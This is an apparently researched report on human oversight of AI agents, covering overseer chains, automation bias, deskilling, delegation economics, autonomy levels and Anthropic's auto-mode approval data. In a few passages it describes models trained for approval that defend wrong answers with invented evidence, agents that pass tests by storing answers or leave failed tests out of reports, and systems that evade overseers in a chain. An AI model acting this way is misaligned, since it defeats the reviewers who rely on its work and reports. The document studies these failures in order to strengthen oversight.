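Suppose the gap is 800 points and the overseer has a 600-point advantage because its job is much easier. With four steps, each system is 200 points more capable than its overseer, which leaves the overseer 400 points ahead. Each overseer then wins 90.9% of the time, and the chance that all four win is 0.909⁴, or 68%. The table compares this with a game in which neither side has an advantage.

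| Steps | Gap at each step | 600-point advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 65% | 0.03% |

A chain helps a lot if checking is much easier than evading the check, but otherwise each added step makes oversight less effective. In the four games, the estimated success rates at a 400-point gap already assume the best number of steps, so changing the number would not improve them. It would probably be more useful to redesign the job to give overseers a larger advantage, for instance by providing tests that the system cannot influence.

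The formula also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. But a system that evades its overseer would then oversee the next system, and might let that one evade oversight too. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, with models that were instructed to play their roles, so their experiments provide little evidence about how a real chain would fail.

Training through a chain of models, in which each student labels data for a larger one, has had some success. Burns and colleagues found that chains helped substantially on chess puzzles, slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. In chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the largest student solved 38.1% of puzzles when trained directly on the smallest model's labels and 39.1% when trained through a chain. The chain helped more when the labels were filtered, raising the share solved from 44.1% to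 48.2%, but training the filters required puzzles with known answers.

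## How well do people catch the errors of automated systems?

Every chain of overseers starts with a person and depends on how well that person catches errors. Psychologists and engineers studied this in control rooms and cockpits long before the question arose for language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account, explains why the overseer's job gets harder as the machine improves. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

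Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Operators who only watch also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an emergency leaves no time for it. When operators have to take over, something unusual has generally gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

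The operator must also check that the machine is doing the job properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than he does. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If the machine weighs more factors than he can, and does it faster, he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

She also reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The forecasting firm may soon face the same problem. Its engineer can review the agent's code because she spent years writing such code, but her successor may not have done so.

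### Bias, boredom and too many requests

Overseers can miss errors because they trust the machine too much, their attention drifts, or they have too much to approve. The result looks the same in the records whatever the cause.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when a person's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. It can affect an alert person judging a single case. For example, a forecaster might see a storm building on the radar, read that the program gives a 5% chance of rain, and decide she must have misread the radar. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians examining mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

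Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people can't stay vigilant for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Approval fatigue comes from having to make too many decisions. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. If the forecasting agent asks 200 times a day and 199 of the requests are harmless, the engineer will soon approve them out of habit.

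Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Sending the engineer fewer requests would reduce her approval fatigue, but she will become less vigilant if hours then pass with nothing to decide. Solving either problem would not help if she believes the agent over the evidence in front of her.

### Physicians with a failing AI system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts notice when an accurate system starts to fail. Forty-eight physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system that the researchers described as 96% accurate. In fact, the researchers had edited the advice so that its accuracy fell every ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. For the last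 ten, they also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to classify each recording before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly, so the later recordings do not seem to have been harder. The advice was leading people away from correct answers. There were only two options, so a physician who answered wrongly when the advice was wrong had gone along with it. This happened in 42% of answers for the last ten cases, which is within the range found for mammograms.

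Few physicians realised that the system was becoming less reliable. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned it without prompting, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes. The decline was hard to see early on. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. She would disagree with it on two or three of the first ten recordings and four or five of the second ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But she would disagree with it on about eight of the last ten.

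Physicians' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question themselves instead of the system.

Judging a case before seeing the advice didn't help physicians. In the last ten cases, those who gave their own answer first ended up with a score of 52%, while those who saw the advice first scored 65%. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the gap could be chance rather than harm from judging first. Still, the trial shows that forming an independent opinion is not enough, because these physicians often gave theirs up after seeing the advice.

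The experiment was artificial in that the system failed much faster than most real ones would and the physicians had no patient to examine. The mismatched pictures also make the last ten cases harder to interpret. However, the physicians saw the same pictures when they gave their first answers, and those answers stayed about as accurate as before.

Even at the start, physicians scored 81% with advice that was 90% correct, so they would have done better to accept all of it. But accepting all of it would have scored zero on the last ten recordings, where the advice was always wrong.

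### When overruling a better machine helps

Suppose the forecasting firm's program is right 90% of the time about whether it will rain tomorrow, and the engineer, looking at the radar, is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 300 days out of 1,000, with the program right on 225 and the engineer right on 75. The table shows what happens if she has the final say.

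| What the engineer does | Program's mistakes corrected | Correct forecasts spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrules the program | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Always follows her own view | 75 | 225 | 75.0% |
| Overrules selectively, with good judgement | 45 | 27 | 91.8% |
| Overrules selectively, with poorer judgement | 45 | 72 | 87.3% |
| Overrules only when she is right | 75 | 0 | 97.5% |

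The engineer improves the forecasts only if she corrects more of them than she spoils. The program is right in three quarters of their disagreements, so she has to be more than three times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right.

She can improve on the program's accuracy if she knows when she is more accurate than it is. Suppose that she is right 95% of the time on the 400 days when the radar picture is clear, and about 62% of the time on the other 600. The program is right 90% of the time on both. On the clear days, they will disagree 56 times, and she will be right in 38 of those cases. If she overrules the program only on clear days, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If she also overruled it on the other days, she would correct 37 of its forecasts there and spoil 207.

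If their mistakes are unrelated, she should overrule the program only on the kinds of day when she is more accurate than it is. But if she is wrong every day the program is wrong, she will never be right when they disagree, so overruling it can only do harm.

If a fault lowers the program's accuracy to 60%, they will disagree on 450 days and she will be right on 300 of them, so she should now follow her own view every time. But someone who has learned to defer to a good program will keep deferring unless she notices that it has changed, and most of the physicians did not notice.

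### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The researchers compared performance using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

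| People with AI, compared with | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI system's help, but when the system was better than they were, the two together usually did worse than the system alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was less than the AI alone. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which the engineer in the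 rain example needed to know.

People can also err by trusting a system too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss correct advice because it contradicts their first impression. The average loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as an overseer does when accepting or rejecting work. When people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

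Gaube and colleagues rank outperforming the better of the person or the system alone as the hardest of three aims for human oversight, above detecting errors and taking over when a system fails. A firm might be satisfied with less. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could also count as successful if people with the system do no worse than people without it, but the physicians in their study did worse with the system once its advice became unreliable.

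On this evidence, giving a reviewer the final say over a system that outperforms her will usually lower average accuracy. That alone doesn't justify removing her, because the experiments mostly measured performance on ordinary cases, while a firm may keep a reviewer mainly to prevent a rare disaster. Preventing one could outweigh many small mistakes. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the AI systems tested are old.

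Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments understate how well people could do. A typical experiment lasted a single session of about 30 cases, and only 10 of the 74 studies behind the 106 experiments told any participants whether they had been right. When people got both the AI's explanations and the correct answers afterwards, they tended to do better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). When they got explanations without the answers, they clearly did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.31).

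None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, because people can't learn when to trust a system without finding out when it was wrong. This need for feedback also limits what training can do for overseers of very capable systems. The engineer finds out the next day whether it rained, but may wait years to learn whether the agent's cloud finding was true.

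### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The evidence that AI erodes existing skills is thin and mixed. The best-known finding comes from Polish endoscopists, physicians who inspect the bowel with a camera. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI detection tool. The share in which the endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

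A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among endoscopists after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI, but their rate after they stopped was not significantly different from their original rate.

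The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the Norwegian results for experienced endoscopists are still compatible with a drop of about five percentage points, close to the six-point drop in Poland. AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six people.

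There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about three quarters of a standard deviation, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an overseer needs most. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the other group having to fix the errors they ran into without AI.

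Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took just a few minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the second group may have been keener to learn. Participants also took the quiz immediately after a short task, so the results don't show what happens to a programmer who works with AI for years.

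*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) illustrates how easily people can misread such data. Students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI. A firm shouldn't assume that its staff are losing their skills, but it has good reason to test whether new staff are acquiring them.

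### Errors that people do not look for

How many errors people catch also depends on how developers trained the system. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training two small models to win approval made their mistakes harder to catch. Among programs that were wrong both before and after training, the share that students accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. People also became more confident in their wrong judgments.

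The training made the models' programs harder to read and left fewer of the common errors that people usually check for. The model that answered reading questions learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly flawed arguments. A detection method had worked almost perfectly on models deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance here.

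We can infer little about current systems from the exact figures for such small models, but the result is still a reason not to assume that an overseer's past record will hold for the next version of a system. A reviewer who has caught 90% of an agent's errors for a year may catch far fewer after an update that used her approvals as a reward.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could arise when overseers are tired. The overseers approve plans that read smoothly, developers count the approvals as successes, and training then makes later plans even easier to skim. Nobody has yet measured this loop in a deployed agent.

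### Remedies and the evidence for them

Aviation research offers some support for making people answer for their decisions. In a 1998 simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no reliable difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In a later experiment by the same group, students made fewer errors when they had to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

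Paying people for accuracy may not be enough to make them catch errors. Wen and colleagues paid their readers twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, and training the model still made the readers worse at judging its answers. Accountability gives people a reason to look harder, which helps if they are able to find the error, but not if they lack the necessary knowledge, like an engineer who doesn't understand clouds.

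Training people to resist automation bias has not eliminated it. AI-Rx, a physician's newsletter, describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of instruction about AI diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the suggestions, and these errors misled them despite their training. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the bias.

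Forming a view first did not protect the physicians who judged heart sounds. Mitchell and colleagues still recommend it, partly because it leaves a record. In the trial, the physicians' first answers stayed accurate while the advice got worse, so a computer comparing the two would have found more and more disagreements. A hospital could use that increase as an alarm even if no individual physician noticed a problem. Judging first may also keep people in practice, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, though it takes more time.

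In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, neither showing people how confident the system was nor showing them explanations made a significant difference on average. Confidence levels seem more likely to help if they are calibrated, meaning that the system is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. They may be more useful for choosing which cases people see. Accuracy rose when Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used confidence this way, whereas showing people the AI's verdict and confidence misled them when the AI was wrong.

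An organisation can measure how well its overseers catch errors by planting known ones in the work they review. Suppose the forecasting firm hides 20 faults in a month's code, and the engineer finds 16 of them and 8 real ones. If she also catches 80% of the real faults, there were about ten, and she missed about two. With only 20 planted faults, though, her true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The estimate also assumes the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, which is doubtful if the system's training has removed the errors people usually look for.

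Mitchell and colleagues would use the test errors an overseer misses to decide when that person needs a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A firm can reduce that risk by planting few errors and telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted. It also has to remove every planted error that nobody found.

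Mitchell and colleagues also propose ways to reduce approval fatigue. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, while programs check whatever doesn't require judgement. The firm could also set limits within which the agent needs no approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends asking for human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk and how easily people can reverse it. These changes make sense because they remove the cause of the fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them.

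They also suggest monitoring the overseers. If the engineer spends less and less time on each review but approves the same share of the work, she may have stopped reading it. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance. An engineer who knows the firm is timing her can also leave a file open while she does something else. Changing her incentives would probably do more good. Someone who reviews an agent's work should not gain from approving it or have to meet an approval target.

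Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because people using a search engine evaluate documents, while people overseeing an agent have to authorise actions within a long plan that is already under way. They agree that better tools and clearer explanations would help, but tools can't relieve a reviewer's fatigue or supply expertise the reviewer never had.

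Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people maintain their expertise by regularly doing the work themselves, much the same remedy that Bainbridge proposed in 1983. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. For the forecasting firm, regular practice would mean paying engineers to write code that its agent could write faster and better.

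## Which tasks should be delegated, and with how much checking?

The forecasting firm's engineers can write some code themselves to stay in practice, but they can't write all of it or study everything the agent produces. The managers have to decide which jobs to delegate and how much time reviewers should spend on each one. Delegation means handing over a task with some discretion over the method, while keeping responsibility for the result.

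Employers faced this choice long before computers, and economists call the difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal gives work to someone who may know more about it than the principal does, or who may want something different. (Economists call that person the agent, but here the word still means an AI system.)

A homeowner who asks a roofer whether she needs a new roof faces hidden information, because he can tell and she can't. Once he starts, she also faces hidden action, since she can't see how carefully he lays the felt under the tiles. Her instructions are also incomplete, because she didn't think to tell him not to park on the flowerbeds.

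The forecasting firm has the same problems. The agent's report may leave out nineteen cloud tests that failed. The agent may have passed a software test by storing the answers. If the firm told the agent only to make the program faster, it may have removed a slow check for faulty rain gauges.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, mistakes that few employers would think to warn a shopkeeper against. Months later, a system with improved models and a second AI agent as "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

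### What carries over from employment

A sales commission gives an employee a reason to work hard when nobody is watching. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is the reward used in its training, which the developer chose before the firm bought the system. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest that most current AI agents have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified reward can still lead them away from what the user intended.

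Contracts also set limits, and these can work better on software than on people. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a permission that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, unless the owner revokes it sooner. If the bank's software refuses payments over the limit, the agent can't overspend, whereas an employee can ignore a spending limit. When one agent hands part of its job to another, Tomašev and colleagues propose that it pass on only the permissions that part requires.

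Reputation is less useful for judging AI agents than for judging employees. An employee's record is useful because the same person will probably be there next year, whereas a developer may replace an AI model overnight. The vending-machine system's good results in one office were also a poor guide to its performance in the next. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs. The firm should therefore keep separate records for different kinds of work and test the agent again after each update.

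Liability deters carelessness in people because they can lose their jobs or savings. An AI agent has neither, so penalties have to target the companies behind it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when one agent passes work to a second, which passes some to a third, each should be answerable for everything further down the chain. At set points, an agent would have to accept full liability for what follows or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An agent's acceptance of liability matters only if a company or an insurer will pay. Gardhouse and colleagues add that agents widen the gaps in information between the company that makes a model, the one that builds it into a product and the one that uses it. That makes it harder to find out whose mistake caused a loss.

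Managers of AI agents have some advantages over employers of people. They can log every command, try the agent on the same job a hundred times before relying on it, and restore the files it changed. If the log is complete, the agent's actions stay hidden mostly when nobody has time to read it.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long used graded scales to describe how much a machine may do alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea work. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to object before it acts, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the operator.

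Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied levels of automation separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The forecasting firm could let software collect satellite data unsupervised but have a meteorologist decide whether to issue a storm warning, a difference that a single level for the whole system would hide.

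Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does.

| Level | User's role | How the forecasting agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests code while the engineer plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the engineer, who can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks the engineer for advice and preferences |
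| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it can't continue or before a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone, while the engineer can only read the logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from ability. A very capable agent can still work at level 1 or 2, and a weak one can work alone on a simple job in a closed environment. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given setting. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then add more user involvement each round until it reached the required score.

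The TrustX framework adopts these levels for rating the risk of agents that companies build themselves. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has its own five levels and matches them to ranges on the 1978 scale. Managers who compare schemes should check whether the labels describe the AI or the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists one scale in which "AI as a consultant" means a system that helps only when a person calls on it, whereas "user as a consultant" in Feng and colleagues' scale means that the agent leads.

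An agent's level depends on who may decide, not on how well that person decides. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that can do something risky after one simple approval is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval. A level 4 agent whose approver notices almost nothing is therefore a level 5 agent in practice.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p, an uncaught error costs L, and a review catches a share d of errors. Out of 1,000 tasks, 1,000 × (1 − p) contain errors. Reviewing every task catches a share d of them, and each catch saves L. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives the most that one review is worth:

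(1 − p) × d × L

If a system does 95% of tasks correctly and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, reviewing 1,000 tasks will catch about 30 errors. If an uncaught error costs $1,000, each review is worth up to $30, which pays for 18 minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. If an uncaught error costs $100,000, each review is worth up to $3,000, or 30 hours of the reviewer's time.

Checking shouldn't necessarily take all that time, since reviewers may find little in the last hours. If L is $100,000, an extra hour of checking at $100 pays for itself only if it raises d by at least two percentage points. If L is $1,000, even an extra six minutes would have to raise d by at least 20 percentage points.

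The formula gives an upper limit because reviewers also reject good work. If the engineer wrongly rejects 5% of correct results and each wrong rejection wastes $200, the average loss is $9.50 per task. That is nearly a third of the value of the $30 review, but only about 0.3% of the value of the $3,000 one.

Review may be worthwhile even when delegation isn't. After review, uncaught errors still cost an average of (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L per task, which is $20 in the first case and $2,000 in the second. Suppose an engineer would charge $800 for the job and get it wrong 3% of the time, while the agent costs $20, and reviewing either one's work costs $20 and catches 60% of errors. The expected totals are:

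- Engineer: $820 + 0.012 × L
- Agent: $40 + 0.02 × L

The agent is cheaper if an uncaught error costs less than $97,500. Above that, the engineer's lower error rate is worth her fee.

The success rate matters as much as the stakes. In November, OpenAI reported a 46% success rate for research tasks of two to four hours. At that rate, the same review would be worth $324 even with L at $1,000. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until every part has a precise check, which should raise d or make reviews cheaper. They also note that for short, routine, low-stakes jobs, arranging the delegation can cost more than the job is worth.

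### Reversible, shared and rare errors

L is smaller if the firm can undo an error. Suppose a fault in the forecasting code costs $100,000 if it goes unnoticed for a month, but only $1,000 if an alarm detects it within the hour and the engineer restores the old version. If the alarm detects 90% of faults, the average loss is $10,900, and a review that was worth $3,000 is now worth only $327. However, restoring the old version can't undo what people have already done because of a faulty forecast, such as a farmer spraying his crop.

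Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude reviewed nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models and classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude could not always tell real actions from tests. If the share is anywhere near that low, a firm could closely review every irreversible action and still leave most of its agents' work unchecked.

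A second reviewer is less valuable if she shares the first one's blind spots, a problem that also weakens AI critics. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%. The second would therefore add 24 percentage points, worth $1,200 per task when L is $100,000, but she would add nothing if she missed every error the first one missed.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask permission before each action by default. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use it and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. Of the 116 that the check missed, the testers refused only six, or about 5%. That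 is well under half their overall rate, so they were a weaker second line of defence than the overall rate suggests.

Errors can also repeat across tasks. If an agent does 100 similar jobs and any misunderstanding would affect all of them, the average loss is no higher than with independent errors, but the firm faces a 5% chance of 100 failures at once, which it may not survive. A careful review of one job could then protect the other 99, so the first review is worth up to 100 times as much as the formula suggests. Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn against delegating everything to a few underlying models, whose failures could spread together.

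The catch rate d can also fall as people tire of approving requests. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. With p at 0.95 and L at $100,000, that drop would cut the value of a review from $850 to $250.

An improving system can have the same effect. If p rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches 5% of errors instead of 60%, the value of the review falls from $3,000 to $50. Uncaught errors would still cost $950 per task on average. The work needs a better check, but a manager who sees only the $50 might conclude that it no longer needs checking.

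### Letting the agent ask

So far the manager has decided in advance what people will review, but an agent can also ask for help when it reaches a risky step. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game in which the agent and a human choose simultaneously at every step. The agent either acts alone or asks, and the human either trusts the agent or oversees it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the agent's action goes ahead.

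Their main result applies when the game has a particular structure, known as a Markov potential game. In such a game, each side's expected total reward has two parts:

- Agent's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the human's strategy
- Human's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the agent's strategy

Suppose the agent stops asking at one step and gains by it. The human's strategy hasn't changed, so the whole gain must come from the shared part of their payoffs, and the human receives it too. She is worse off only if the separate part of her payoff falls by more than that gain. Overman and Bayati exclude this case with an "ask-burden" assumption, which treats deferring as burdensome. Under these conditions, extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human.

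For example, suppose the agent gains 3 points by no longer asking about routine file changes. The shared part rises by 3, so the engineer gains 4 if she also saves 1 point from fewer interruptions. But if she relied on those requests to learn what the agent was doing, and loses 5 points without them, she ends up 2 points worse off. The ask-burden assumption is then false, and the guarantee does not apply.

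A second result covers a game in which both sides receive the same reward, minus penalties for unsafe actions and small deductions for asking and overseeing. Of the safe pairs of strategies, one uses the least oversight, and neither side gains by switching from it to another safe strategy. Overman and Bayati present their conditions as specifications for a designer to meet. But a designer can penalise only the unsafe actions that someone detects, so the method still depends on a reliable check during training.

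In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Its simulated overseer knew nothing about the destination and picked random moves that avoided immediate danger. The agent learned to ask the overseer near lava, the overseer learned to intervene there, and they finished without a violation. This supports the idea that a less capable overseer can help if she can recognise danger. In a more realistic test, two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and the overseer in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and training reduced safety violations. Neither test involved people, so the results don't show how a tired engineer would respond to the agent's requests.

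Overman and Bayati gave the human no way to override an agent that doesn't ask, because they wanted to study what makes an agent defer. A firm that can avoid that restriction has no reason to accept it.

### How people supervise agents in practice

By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent running time per eight-hour day. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. Agents still needed help at least once on over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and estimate task length, and it excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the exact share is less certain than the finding that long tasks need steering.

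Anthropic's February data show that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also give it harder jobs, which would need more correction.

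People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), as one would expect if instructions are usually incomplete. Claude also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches, though nobody has shown that it stopped at the right moments. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

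People did not always focus on the work where their attention would be most valuable. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If complex work fails more often or does more harm when it fails, then under the review rule, people should be more involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, so the firm would do better to review a plan at the start and the result at the end.

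There is some evidence that people review plans more carefully than requests for permission. Claude Code's users approved 97% of those requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The rejections suggest that users were reading the plans, but they don't show how often users caught mistakes, since many may simply have preferred another plan.

In August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained serious harm that the user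 hadn't asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when it runs for longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant approvals but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious damage. In terms of the review rule, he would reduce L instead of relying on a high d.

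That approach takes effort too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from everything else, as safe but hard to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. Those reviewers would have to be far more careful than the testers were.

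### The authority to stop

Checking prevents harm only if the reviewer can also stop the work, and *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that a critic may lack that authority.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above finishing a task, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to revise it before it guides development from 2027, so the draft states the company's intent but is not evidence that its models comply.

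How strongly someone should suspect a fault before stopping an agent depends on the cost of stopping. Suppose the forecasting agent is moving the firm's weather records to a new database, and stopping it would waste $5,000 of work. If stopping would prevent a fault from causing a $100,000 loss, the engineer should stop the agent when she thinks the chance of a fault is above 5%. If the agent saves its progress every hour, so that stopping wastes only $500, she should stop it at anything above 0.5%. Frequent save points therefore make oversight cheaper and more effective, because the engineer can act on weaker suspicions. They also reduce the danger of leaving a database half moved, which can be worse than either finishing or never starting.

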